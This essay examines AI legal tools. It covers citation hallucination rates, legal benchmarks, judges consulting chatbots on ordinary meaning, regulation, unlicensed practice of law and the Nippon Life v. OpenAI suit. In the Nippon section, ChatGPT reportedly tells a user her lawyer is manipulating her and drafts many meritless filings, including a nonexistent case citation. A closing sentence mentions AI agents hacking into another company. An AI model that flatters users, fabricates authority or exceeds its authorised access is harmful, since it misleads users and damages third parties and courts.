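Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. If errors were independent, a document with ten citations would have a 12% chance of containing at least one hallucination at the lower rate and a 49% chance at the higher rate. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so checking takes longer. OpenAI has released better models since, but these results show that a newer model does not necessarily cite more reliably than an older one.

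Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluation company, tests the latest models on general factual recall. Claude Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the best overall score, 54 compared with Fable's 46. The difference comes from how the models handle questions they cannot answer. The score is roughly the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, with no penalty for declining to answer. Fable's figures imply that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and declined about 10%. Gemini got at most 66% right, which implies that it got no more than about 12% wrong. Law is only one of six subjects in the test, and a model with a good legal database would do better than one working from memory. Still, Gemini may be safer for a person who cannot check its answers.

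Other tests from 2026 cover long legal assignments, and their results depend heavily on the grading. *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* (Baruo, 2026) reports that leading models completed fewer than 10% of the more than 1,200 tasks in a benchmark released by Harvey, a legal AI company. Each task has about 60 criteria, and a model fails the task if it misses any of them. A model with a 96% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would complete only about 8% of such tasks.

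Thomson Reuters used a more lenient measure for CoCounsel. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reports that experienced attorneys preferred CoCounsel's work to an expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of 50 tasks. CoCounsel finished each task in under eight minutes, while a lawyer would take about six hours. These results are impressive, but preferences don't measure how often CoCounsel was wrong, and Alexander is Thomson Reuters' head of reliability for the product.

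These results are hard to combine. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that evaluations of legal AI come out slowly and measure different tasks. Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *There's No Free Benchmark*, warn that interested parties can take control of the tests or weaken them. Most of the newest evidence on specialist products comes from the companies that sell them.

### Questions about government rules

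GDS has tested GOV.UK Chat with questions from the public. In the first pilot, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions using a version on the website. In the second, 641 people used a version in the GOV.UK app for four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, which GDS credits to its data scientists and better underlying models. The chatbot now answers 88% of questions within its scope.

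GDS rates an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Inaccurate answers often deal with only part of the question, and Magesh and colleagues would count these as correct if the part given was true. The 90% figure is based on a demanding standard in this respect, although GDS checks answers against the guidance and not the law.

Suppose people ask 1,000 questions within the chatbot's scope, and assume that both rates apply to the same questions, which GDS does not confirm:

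- The chatbot answers 880 and leaves 120 unanswered.
- Of the 880 answers, 792 are fully accurate.
- The other 88 fall short in some way.

So about 79% of the questions get a fully accurate answer. GDS could raise the 90% accuracy rate by having the chatbot decline more questions. If it declined another 80 of every 1,000 questions, and half of those would have had flawed answers, accuracy would rise to 94%, but only 752 people would get a fully accurate answer instead of 792. Accuracy rates should therefore be reported with the share of questions the chatbot answers.

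*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* tests general chatbots in a similar way, but without web search. The Open Data Institute and its partners used a model to write questions and reference answers from 2,781 GOV.UK pages, with the questions worded the way people ask for help on forums such as Reddit. A second model split each chatbot's reply into separate claims and checked them against the reference answer.

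The score, called F1@K, combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the reply's claims that the reference supports, and recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, up to a maximum of 1. F1@K is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1@K = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the reference contains four facts and a reply makes six claims, three of them supported, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.75 and the score is 0.6. A score of 0.87 does not mean that 87% of answers were right.

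Average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87, with a minority of very bad answers pulling the averages below the typical score. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of about 0.96 but an average of 0.81. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a lower median, 0.92, but a higher average, 0.87. Someone asking a single important question might reasonably prefer Haiku, which gave fewer excellent answers but also fewer terrible ones. Refusal rates were between 0% and 1.4%.

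People checked only 100 of the benchmark's reference answers. The answers also go out of date when the rules change, so a model that correctly applies a new rule can lose marks. The judge was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which was also one of the 11 models tested, and it may have been too lenient. Haiku's replies contained nearly 17 more claims on average than the reference answers. Their high scores mean the judge accepted far more claims than a short reference has facts. Either the replies were very repetitive or the judge accepted unsupported claims. The differences between models are probably more reliable than the absolute scores.

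### What the averages hide

An average treats serious and trivial mistakes alike. In an example from the Open Data Institute, Llama 3.1 8B described a court order as essential for adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. A parent who believed this could spend money on an unnecessary court case. Another model gave a pregnant woman the wrong answer that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland, but she would probably find out when she applied. Under the GDS measure, an answer counts as inaccurate whether it omits a minor step or wrongly rules out a large tax bill.

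Averages are also of little use for judging unusual situations, since a test with a few hundred questions can include only a few of each kind. One Vals AI question was about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers recognised that it concerned selling securities and scored 100%, but some of the AI products answered as if it were about real estate, and the AI scores ranged from 3% to 80%. A firm that works in that area would care more about this result than about the overall 78%.

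Self-represented litigants, who conduct court cases without a lawyer, may also get less accurate answers than the averages suggest. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that their everyday wording and mistaken ideas about the law are likely to produce more errors than the questions in legal benchmarks. This is plausible, particularly for tests with questions written by law firms, but the paper assumes the effect rather than measuring it.

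None of these tests measured whether users could spot the wrong answers, and a 90% accurate tool is much more useful if they can. Software can give them only limited help with this. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into legal briefs, then had GPT-5 check the briefs with access to case-law searches. It caught 84% of the bad citations, but its overall score implies that only about 41% of the citations it flagged were bad.

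In the GOV.UK illustration, the 120 people whose questions go unanswered know they must look elsewhere. The 88 who get flawed answers may not know this, because their answers come in the same format and confident style as the 792 good ones.

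## What makes an interpretation of law authoritative

In that illustration, the 792 accurate answers have no more legal force than the 88 flawed ones. But an authoritative interpretation can bind even when it is wrong, as happened in the case of a robber in Florida.

A panel of judges on the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, has to follow an earlier panel's interpretation of the law until the Supreme Court or the full Eleventh Circuit overrules it, even if the later panel disagrees. In *United States v. Deleon*, Joseph Deleon had robbed a convenience store by pointing a gun at the cashier across the counter. Nothing in the record suggests that he touched the cashier. The federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if "any person was physically restrained" during a robbery, and the trial judge applied that increase. Judge Rosenbaum (2024) wrote for a panel of three appeal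 judges, all of whom thought that a threat alone is not a physical restraint. They upheld the sentence because earlier panels had applied the increase whenever a robber left victims "no alternative but compliance".

A chatbot that used only the guideline might have told Deleon that the increase did not apply. Every judge on the panel would have agreed with that reading, but he would still have received the longer sentence. The answer also depended on where he was. Rosenbaum counted at least five other federal appeal courts that read the same words narrowly and four that read them broadly, as the Eleventh Circuit did.

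The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025), which writes the guidelines, then changed the text with effect from 1 November 2025. The increase now applies only if someone restricted a victim's movement "through physical contact or confinement", according to the Commission's *2024 2025 Prison and Sentencing Impact Assessment*. *Deleon* is still a real decision by the right court, but it interprets the old wording, so a research tool that cited it for the current rule would be wrong.

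### Who can settle a point

Courts settle the meaning of a law by deciding disputes about it, and higher courts bind lower ones. In the United States, a state's highest court has final authority over the meaning of that state's law, even in federal court. The Eleventh Circuit (2024) applied Alabama law in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a dispute over an insurance policy. One of the judges, Kevin Newsom, thought the Alabama Supreme Court had misread a statute about insurance applications, partly because of a missing comma. He followed its reading anyway, "even if erroneous".

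The only part of a judgment that binds later courts is the holding, which is what the court needed to decide to resolve the case. Other remarks are only persuasive, so a later court may consider them but can disagree. About a year before *Deleon*, another Eleventh Circuit panel remarked that it would have had "a closer case" if a robber had simply pointed a gun at someone behind a counter, taken the money and left. Those are almost exactly Deleon's facts, but the remark did not help him. An AI research tool could have quoted that passage accurately and linked to it, and a lawyer who followed the link would have found a recent, published statement by the right court. To see that the statement did not bind later panels, the lawyer would have had to work out what the earlier panel needed to decide.

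Official guidance usually does not bind courts, but for forty years American courts had to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still give weight to an agency's view, especially if it has been consistent or draws on the agency's expertise, and Congress can leave some choices to an agency. An AI answer based on an agency's website is therefore a useful guide to how the agency will probably act, but a court may reject the agency's reading.

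Courts may give little weight to an explanation of a rule, even when it comes from the people who wrote the rule. The Sentencing Commission publishes a commentary on its guidelines, which at the time of Deleon's appeal defined physical restraint by the examples of tying, binding or locking someone up. In the Eleventh Circuit, judges may turn to the commentary only if the guideline is still ambiguous after they have tried the usual methods of interpretation.

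UK courts decide the meaning of a statute for themselves, but they generally expect a public body to follow its own published policy unless it has a good reason not to. Guidance can therefore commit a department to a position without determining what the statute means. Someone who wants to hold a department to its policy should rely on the published text, because a chatbot's paraphrase may leave out a condition.

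A taxpayer who wants more certainty can sometimes ask for an individual ruling. The US Internal Revenue Service issues private letter rulings on how tax law applies to a transaction the taxpayer has described. The ruling generally binds the agency in its dealings with that taxpayer, but other people cannot use it as precedent. The taxpayer has to disclose all relevant facts and can lose the ruling's protection by leaving some out. GOV.UK Chat, in contrast, answered the winter fuel question without asking about other income.

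A lawyer's opinion binds neither the court nor the other side. Clients pay for it because a good lawyer can predict what a court would do and argue for the result they want. An AI answer binds nobody either, however accurate it is. It can gain legal force only if someone with authority adopts it. If a judge copied a chatbot's definition into the holding of a case, lower courts would have to follow the definition because the judge had adopted it. Whether judges should consult models for definitions has been debated since Judge Newsom tried it in 2024.

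### What Newsom asked the models

Courts often give an undefined word in a contract or statute its ordinary meaning. In *Snell*, the word was "landscaping", which James Snell's insurance policy covered but did not define. Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a wooden surround. When he was sued over a child's injury, his insurer refused to defend him.

Newsom tried dictionaries first but could not draw one consistent test from them. Requiring plants or other natural features would exclude walkways and lights, while requiring a decorative purpose would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement. Photographs of the trampoline did not look much like landscaping to him, but he could not explain why. One of his clerks then asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?"

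ChatGPT defined landscaping as changing the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes" and gave paths and fences among its examples. When the clerk asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted, it answered yes. Google's chatbot, then called Bard, answered that this depended on whether one defined the word broadly or narrowly, and that it was "a matter of opinion". Newsom concluded from the two models that Snell's work "just might be landscaping". ChatGPT's answer supports that conclusion, but Bard had only restated the parties' disagreement. The chatbots' answers did not affect the result, because Snell had said in his insurance application that he did not install playground equipment, and Alabama law made the application part of the policy.

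Newsom mainly argues for consulting models because they learn from a vast amount of ordinary writing, so they should be good at predicting how people use words. They can also use context to tell whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and they cost little or nothing to use. He thinks a judge who publishes the questions and answers is more open than one who picks a dictionary definition without explaining the choice. He wanted models to be one aid alongside dictionaries and the usual rules of interpretation. He later decided that asking about the trampoline had probably been a mistake, because a model could help with what a word generally means, but applying that meaning to the facts was his job.

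In *Deleon*, Newsom asked only the general question of what "physically restrained" ordinarily means. Dictionaries define the two words separately, but he knew of no reputable one that defined the phrase. He asked Claude twice and was worried when the answers differed slightly. He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each, in a new chat every time. The 30 answers varied in length and examples, but they consistently described some physical force, device or barrier. Newsom came to see the small differences as reassuring, since members of the public would also phrase their definitions differently while agreeing on the core.

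The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Asking one model the same question ten times shows how consistent its answers are, which is different from asking ten people. The definitions also left room for argument about the robbery. One of Claude's answers included blocking someone's path, and the trial judge had found that Deleon's gun kept the cashier in one spot. A clerk got the most helpful answer from one of OpenAI's models by setting its randomness to zero. That answer contrasted physical measures with "verbal commands or psychological tactics", which supports the judges' reading. But precedent had already decided the appeal, so the models again made no difference to the outcome.

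### Measuring the meaning of "flood"

In *Generative Interpretation*, Arbel and Hoffman (2024) go further than Newsom and argue that models could become a standard tool for interpreting contracts. They open with the litigation after Hurricane Katrina, when levees broke and water covered much of New Orleans. Homeowners' insurance excluded damage from a "flood". Policyholders argued that the word might not cover a disaster caused by human negligence, and tens of billions of dollars depended on the answer. A federal appeals court consulted four dictionaries, an encyclopedia and two treatises, among other sources, and decided that the word applied whatever the cause.

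Arbel and Hoffman converted the exclusion clause and other phrases into vectors with ten embedding models, the kind of model GOV.UK Chat uses to search by meaning. They measured how far each phrase was from the clause. Common phrases about floods did not separate by whether the cause was natural or human, while unrelated test phrases such as "tears of joy" were further away. They consider this inexpensive, objective support for the court's decision. They used ten models because they had found that the method's results could be fragile.

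Phrases can have similar vectors for many reasons. "Fire" was closer to the flood clause than "tears of joy" was, perhaps because homeowners insure against both fires and floods. People also often mention broken levees and floods together, whether or not they think their insurance excludes the damage. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that a sensible result may not be correct, and that judges must still decide whether the words are close enough to make the meaning clear.

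Contracts are a less alarming place to start using AI for interpretation than criminal law. Ben-Shahar (2023), in *Towards the End of Normative Interpretation of Contracts*, calls reading their text one of a judge's more "technical, apolitical" tasks. The Katrina case does not fit that description very well, since critics accused the court of favouring business. Still, work on the idea has continued. In *Contract MadLibs*, Hoffman introduces *Generative Gap Filling*, a new draft with Arbel, while recognising that AI answers can be very plausible without anyone knowing whether they are right.

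### Do the objections also apply to dictionaries and surveys?

*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that models are not ready to interpret law because a method of interpretation must give consistent results and measure what its supporters say it measures, and models do not yet do either. A survey that put improvised questions to one person would fail the first requirement. A survey that asked cereal buyers how hot the surface of the sun is would fail the second, however many people took part.

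Grimmelmann and colleagues reworked examples from supporters of the method and found that small changes to the model, its settings or the input could change the answer, often enough to change who would win. Jonathan Choi, a law professor whose earlier work Arbel and Hoffman build on, reached a similar conclusion in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*. Newsom proposes trying several prompts and models and publishing everything. This would expose a judge who had shopped around for a convenient answer, but it would not help an honest judge decide what to do when the answers conflict.

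A printed dictionary gives the same definition every time, but judges can choose between dictionaries and between the definitions in each one, and Newsom admits that they rarely explain their choice. The Katrina court used four dictionaries, and its analysis was still criticised as misleading. Survey results also depend on how the questions are worded, but courts have long experience with surveys in trademark cases, and the other side can examine and criticise the questionnaire.

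Human judgement can be unstable too. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) asked two OpenAI models to rate the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10 in simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases, presenting the same evidence in different orders. The order affected the ratings by GPT-4o and, to a lesser extent, GPT-5.2, and better prompts did not reliably fix this. In the earlier human study on which the test was based, people, including judges and other legal professionals, also gave higher guilt ratings when the incriminating evidence came last. These findings concern guilt rather than the meaning of words, but they make it hard to argue that a model would free judges from irrelevant influences.

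The objection about training data is more damaging to the case for models. Newsom's argument depends on models having learned from ordinary usage, but he concedes that he is unsure what the data contain and that it is nearly impossible to tell which texts shaped an answer. Companies also train chatbots on human feedback, so a chatbot's definition partly reflects how the developer wants it to respond. Grimmelmann and colleagues cite a forthcoming paper by Brandon Waldon and others, which argues that treating models as "super-judges" of ordinary meaning relies on myths about how they work.

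Dictionaries are not fully transparent either. Merriam-Webster describes how its editors collect examples of usage, but not why they settled on each definition. However, dictionaries have dated editions, so a judge interpreting a law from 1868 can look for one from that period. Newsom did not know whether anyone could limit a model's answer to usage from a given period. A new survey cannot show how people used a word in 1868, but it is useful for current usage because the researchers can describe who answered. Dictionaries can also record regional meanings that a model leaves out. When Newsom's chambers asked ChatGPT about "toboggan", it described only a sled, but Merriam-Webster's dictionary adds that in parts of the United States the word can mean a stocking cap.

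A judge also risks presenting a choice between meanings as a fact about language. Only the broader of Bard's two definitions of landscaping included the trampoline, and usage data cannot determine which definition the insurance policy should have. This objection applies equally to dictionaries and surveys. If 60% of people called the trampoline landscaping, a court would still have to decide whether 60% was enough, or whether the disagreement made the policy ambiguous. US courts often resolve ambiguity in an insurance policy in favour of the customer, so that decision could settle the case.

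Unlike the other two methods, chatbots supply an argument along with the answer. ChatGPT's output described the trampoline as a deliberate change to the outdoor environment that made the area more usable. Grimmelmann and colleagues worry that such fluent reasoning persuades readers even though nobody has done the legal work it appears to describe. A dictionary entry is much less likely to have that effect.

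### What people and models find reasonable

Many legal rules depend on what is reasonable, and models' judgments of this can be compared directly with people's. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) reports answers to 25 questions from 26 models, made by six developers, and from 500 people. Each question called for a number, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home. About half the people gave an amount they considered reasonable, and the others gave one they considered ideal. Each model answered every question 20 times, without searching for documents or receiving further facts.

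The models' answers were broadly similar to the people's reasonable amounts, although the two sets of answers differed statistically on 23 of the 25 questions. Several differences favoured the government or companies:

| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
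| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
| Length of a ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues call this tilt preliminary, because they did not choose the questions to test for it and some other answers showed no clear direction. Part of the tilt may also come from the models' knowledge of the law. US immigration law sets a 90-day period to remove someone after a final order and generally provides for detention during that time, so the models may have been repeating the statute while the people gave their own opinions. The models could also have been repeating the law on landlords' notice, since most of them answered 24 hours, a common legal minimum. No similar rule explains why models would have carmakers spend so much less on safety.

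The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of men, white people, people aged 45 or over and people with degrees. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

The models' lack of disagreement may be a bigger problem for judges. On the price of a permit for a demonstration in a public park, at least half of the models' answers were exactly $50, while half of the people's answers were at least $75 away from the human median. A judge who consulted several models could easily conclude that the answer was obvious even though the public was divided. The same could happen with the meaning of a word, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on Newsom's 30 matching definitions.

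Patel and colleagues' survey of 500 people cost about $700 before fees and the researchers' time, although Newsom dismissed surveys as "wildly impractical" for courts. Participants took just under seven minutes and were paid an average of $12.57 an hour. A survey for a real case would need a more careful sample and probably an expert witness. Even so, when a lot of money depends on one word, asking people is a realistic alternative to asking a model to predict their answers.

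### Limits on handing over the decision

The EU's AI Act has a high-risk category for systems intended to help courts research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. The category also covers similar uses in arbitration and other out-of-court dispute resolution. The Act allows these systems but imposes duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Its preamble says that people must continue to make the final decisions. Purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments, are not included in the category.

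The classification depends on what a system's provider intends it for. A product sold to courts for legal interpretation is clearly covered, but a judge who asks a general chatbot about "landscaping" may be using a system outside the category for much the same purpose. As passed in 2024, the Act applied the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so the current date is the one in the Act as amended.

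California has a more direct rule, but it applies mainly to arbitrators, the private decision-makers whom parties use instead of a court. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 574 in autumn 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Carolino (2026) reports in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* that the law bars arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI. It also bars them from relying on AI-generated information from outside the case record unless they tell the parties first.

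Judge Newsom's two questions show how the rule might work. An arbitrator who asked a chatbot for the general meaning of "landscaping" would probably have to disclose having done so before using the answer. An arbitrator who asked whether the trampoline counted as landscaping, and simply adopted the reply, would probably have delegated part of the decision. Many cases would fall between these, such as an arbitrator who reaches a tentative view and then asks a chatbot to confirm it.

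California's rules for judges are less strict. The think tank R Street described the version of the bill that the state Senate passed in January 2026 as barring judges from delegating decisions to AI. According to Carolino, the ban in the signed law applies to arbitrators. For courts, the law requires the Judicial Council, which makes court rules, to revisit its existing standard publicly as the technology develops.

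Many American courts are more cautious than the law requires. R Street reports that 70% of state courts prohibit employees from using AI tools for court business. It also describes a National Center for State Courts framework that sorts uses by risk. Under this framework, automated decisions about imprisonment are unacceptable, while sentencing recommendations are high-risk and need a human to make the final decision. Legal research and drafting opinions are moderate-risk, provided that someone actively checks the output for accuracy.

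Asking what "physically restrained" means would presumably count as legal research, but in *Deleon* the length of a prison sentence depended on the answer. A judge would probably also find a model's answer hard to check. The judge can read a case that a model cites, but the ordinary meaning of a phrase has no primary source. The judge would have to compare the answer with dictionaries, examples of usage or a survey, which is most of the work the model was supposed to save.

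## The line between legal information and legal advice

In most of the United States, it is unlawful to advise someone on their own legal position without a licence, even if the advice is correct. Lawyers call this the unauthorised practice of law. Anyone may explain what the law says in general, so a company that runs a legal chatbot has good reason to care whether its answers count as information or advice. American courts have never settled on one test for telling them apart, and the four or more they have used can classify the same answer differently.

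### Four tests and one eviction

Under one common test, information becomes advice once somebody applies the law to a particular person's facts. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* draws the line at a "tailored legal conclusion" about a specific user's situation. Its borderline example is a car buyer who asks Siri whether a warranty is reasonable. Siri replies that thirteen other dealers offer similar terms and that the buyer won't find a better deal nearby. This answer does little harm, since hardly anyone would pay a lawyer to compare used-car warranties.

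Many American courts use a different test for their own staff. A clerk can explain how to file a form but can't tell someone whether to file it, because recommending a course of action counts as legal advice.

Drafting can also count as legal practice. The Illinois Supreme Court's 1933 definition, which Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) quotes in a lawsuit against OpenAI, includes preparing pleadings (the documents in which each side sets out its case) and "legal instruments of all kinds", along with "all advice to clients".

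The last test is whether there is a relationship of trust. Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer, published *How to Avoid Probate!* in the 1960s, with forms and instructions for readers to use themselves. A New York lawyers' association tried to stop him. In 1967 the state's highest court sided with Dacey, adopting a dissenting judge's view that publishing a book does not create a relationship of confidence and trust with any particular reader.

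Suppose an Illinois tenant is behind on her rent. Her landlord hands her a written demand for it on Monday and files for eviction on Thursday. She could ask a chatbot for progressively more help:

| Question | Applying law to facts | Recommending action | Drafting | Relationship of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the notice period?" | Information | Information | Information | Information |
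| "He gave me notice on Monday and filed on Thursday. Is that legal?" | Advice | Information | Information | Unclear |
| "Should I pay or fight it?" | Advice | Advice | Information | Unclear |
| "Write my defence." | Advice | Usually advice | Advice | Unclear |

Even the answer to "What is the notice period?" depends on the tenant's situation. In Illinois, a tenant has at least five days to pay overdue rent before the landlord can end the lease, but a landlord who simply wants to end a month-to-month tenancy must usually give 30 days' notice. A careful tool would mention both periods or ask which situation the tenant is in. Asking would make its answer more useful but also closer to legal advice.

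"He filed too early" is a conclusion about her case, even though it takes no legal training to work out that Thursday is less than five days after Monday. The conclusion is valuable because a court might dismiss the eviction, but it could be wrong, for example if the landlord had served an earlier notice that she forgot to mention.

Someone who asks an AI tool to write a defence is usually also asking for a recommendation, because somebody has to choose which arguments to include. A program that only copied the user's own words into a court form would carry less legal risk, since some states let non-lawyers type up what a customer dictates.

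The trust test is the hardest to apply to a chatbot. Dacey's book gave every reader the same text, while a chatbot responds to the tenant's own facts and uses what she said earlier. Some people who shared their chatbot conversations with JUSTICE had told the chatbot they were frightened of court, which is the kind of thing people tell a lawyer. But no person has promised to be loyal to the tenant. The chatbot may well be advising her if her own trust is enough to meet the test, but not if the test requires somebody who owes her a duty.

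### What a licence adds

A lawyer who takes the tenant's case owes her a duty of care, so she can sue for negligence if the lawyer misses an obvious defence. The lawyer's insurance may cover the loss. Solicitors' firms in England and Wales must carry at least £2 million of cover per claim, but most American states don't require malpractice insurance. A regulator can also discipline the lawyer or end their career. The lawyer must keep what the tenant tells them confidential, and a court will usually respect that confidentiality.

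*United States v. Heppner* shows that a person who confides in a chatbot instead of a lawyer can lose the protection of attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications with a lawyer. Bradley Heppner, a former executive facing federal fraud charges, had used the consumer version of Anthropic's Claude to work on his defence, though his lawyers had not asked him to. Prosecutors sought the resulting documents, and on 10 February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that the privilege did not cover them.

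Stanford Law School explains that, under the ruling, privilege requires a trusting relationship with a licensed human professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline. Heppner's conversations weren't confidential either, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose user data to third parties, including government authorities. Rakoff also refused to protect the documents as "work product" (material prepared for a legal case) because Heppner's lawyers had not directed the work.

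On the same day, a magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* The claimant was representing herself and had used ChatGPT to prepare her case, and the judge treated her materials as protected work product. Under the precedents that applied there, she would lose that protection by disclosing the materials to her opponent, but not by typing them into a tool.

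The two rulings are compatible, since Warner was acting as her own lawyer and Heppner was not. Together they mean that a person with a lawyer may take a bigger risk by consulting a chatbot on their own than a person without one. The Illinois tenant is in Warner's position, so her landlord might not be able to obtain her drafts. But work product protection would not require the chatbot company to keep them secret, and one magistrate judge's ruling does not bind a court in Illinois.

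### The same questions in England and Wales

Some American states once had loose rules on who could practise law. An 1842 law in New Hampshire gave the right to every citizen over 21, and Indiana's 1851 constitution gave it to every voter, according to Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*. Illinois was already stricter. In 1841 its Supreme Court rejected a document signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, citing the need to protect people from the "unskillfulness of pretenders". Later in the 19th century, corporations began doing legal work without lawyers, and Illinois passed a separate law banning this in 1917. Ever since, it has been hard to tell how far such rules protect the public and how far they protect lawyers from competition.

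England and Wales reserve much less. The Legal Services Act 2007 lists six reserved activities:

- appearing in court on someone's behalf
- conducting litigation
- preparing certain documents, including some for land transfers and court proceedings
- some probate work
- notarial work
- administering oaths

General legal advice is not on the list of reserved activities. A company without a licence could charge a tenant in Leeds to tell her what the notice period is, whether her landlord has followed the rules and whether she should fight the eviction, as long as nobody falsely claimed to be a solicitor. Only a request to write her defence would come near a reserved activity, because preparing documents for court proceedings is restricted, with exceptions. It is unclear how this restriction would apply to a company whose software wrote the defence. Some subjects also have their own rules, and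 immigration advice, for instance, is restricted under a different Act.

The government chose to stop GOV.UK Chat from giving advice, since English law generally doesn't require a licence for it. A private company could offer to advise on the same housing question, and the customer might not realise how little protection she had. The Legal Ombudsman, who handles complaints about lawyers, generally cannot help with an unregulated adviser, and such an adviser doesn't have to be insured.

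### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

One of the first lawsuits to test American licensing rules against a major AI company arose from a disability claim. Graciela Dela Torre had disability cover from Nippon Life Insurance Company of America through her employer, Nippon Express USA. She claimed in 2019 for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. The insurer paid until November 2021, when it decided she no longer met the policy's definition of disabled, and she sued.

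They settled the case on 2 January 2024. Dela Torre received a payment and gave up all claims connected to the policy. The court then dismissed her case "with prejudice", meaning she could not bring it again.

The account of what happened next comes mainly from the complaint that Nippon Life Insurance Company of America filed against OpenAI in March 2026, and much of it is still unproven. In January 2025 Dela Torre told her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement because of errors and missing documents. He replied that there had been no such errors, that she had signed a release and that the case could not be reopened. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted. ChatGPT answered that he was dismissing her perspective and manipulating her emotionally. She fired her lawyers and kept using ChatGPT.

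ChatGPT drafted a motion to reopen Dela Torre's case under Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The rule lets a court reopen a finished case in limited circumstances, so her lawyer's answer was slightly too absolute. But its misconduct provision applies to an opposing party, and Dela Torre was accusing her own lawyers of pressuring her to sign a blank signature page. ChatGPT had found a real procedure but applied it badly to her facts. On 13 February 2025 the judge refused to reopen the case, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason".

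Dela Torre filed another 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in that case. She had also started a second lawsuit, against two other companies, and added Nippon to it in March. By the time Nippon sued OpenAI, she had filed 44 motions and similar requests in the second case, plus 14 separate requests for the court to accept facts without proof. One filing cited a federal decision called *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.* that does not exist. (The Illinois Supreme Court decided a real case of that name in 2011, also about an arbitration clause, so ChatGPT may have garbled it.)

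Nippon says ChatGPT drafted or helped draft all these filings. Its evidence includes their tone and formatting, such as matching "scales of justice" icons. Style alone would be weak evidence that ChatGPT was used for every document, but Dela Torre herself described ChatGPT to the court as a tool for people without lawyers.

Nippon makes three claims against OpenAI:

- **Interference with a contract.** OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement.
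- **Abuse of process.** OpenAI helped her use the courts to harass Nippon.
- **Unlicensed practice of law.** ChatGPT gave her legal analysis and advice and drafted her court papers without a licence.

The plaintiff is asking for $300,000 for its legal costs and other losses, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. The order could matter far more than the money, because OpenAI might have to stop ChatGPT from answering many of the questions that Illinois residents now ask it.

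### Is ChatGPT a tool or an adviser?

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in May 2026, arguing that ChatGPT is not a person and does not have or use "any degree of legal knowledge or skill", according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. It called ChatGPT a "helpful tool and research aid" that improves access to justice. It argued that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use a tool to do it, and that the judge in her case was there to decide whether her arguments were any good. OpenAI also pointed out that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice.

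Kalish thinks OpenAI is inconsistent when it praises ChatGPT's usefulness to people without lawyers but also describes it as a system that predicts words. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a legal textbook is useful and has no intentions. But it is much harder to accept that a system that can write a whole motion uses no "degree of legal knowledge", at least in the ordinary sense of the words. Kalish also points out that a friend without a licence who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law.

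Nippon replied that OpenAI is responsible for its tool, as a manufacturer is for a product. It argued that the way OpenAI trained the model showed an intention to interfere with the settlement, and that OpenAI knew about the conversations because it monitors chats. It also cited legal scholars who argue that AI agents can show signs the law associates with intent, such as persistence and changing strategy. OpenAI answered that persistence is not enough to show intent and that the question is whether the AI desired the outcome.

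Nippon later gave the court OpenAI's own report on an incident in which AI agents hacked into another company. OpenAI had described those agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal. That description is embarrassing for OpenAI, which argues that its chatbot only predicts words, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone or anything wanted Dela Torre to break her settlement.

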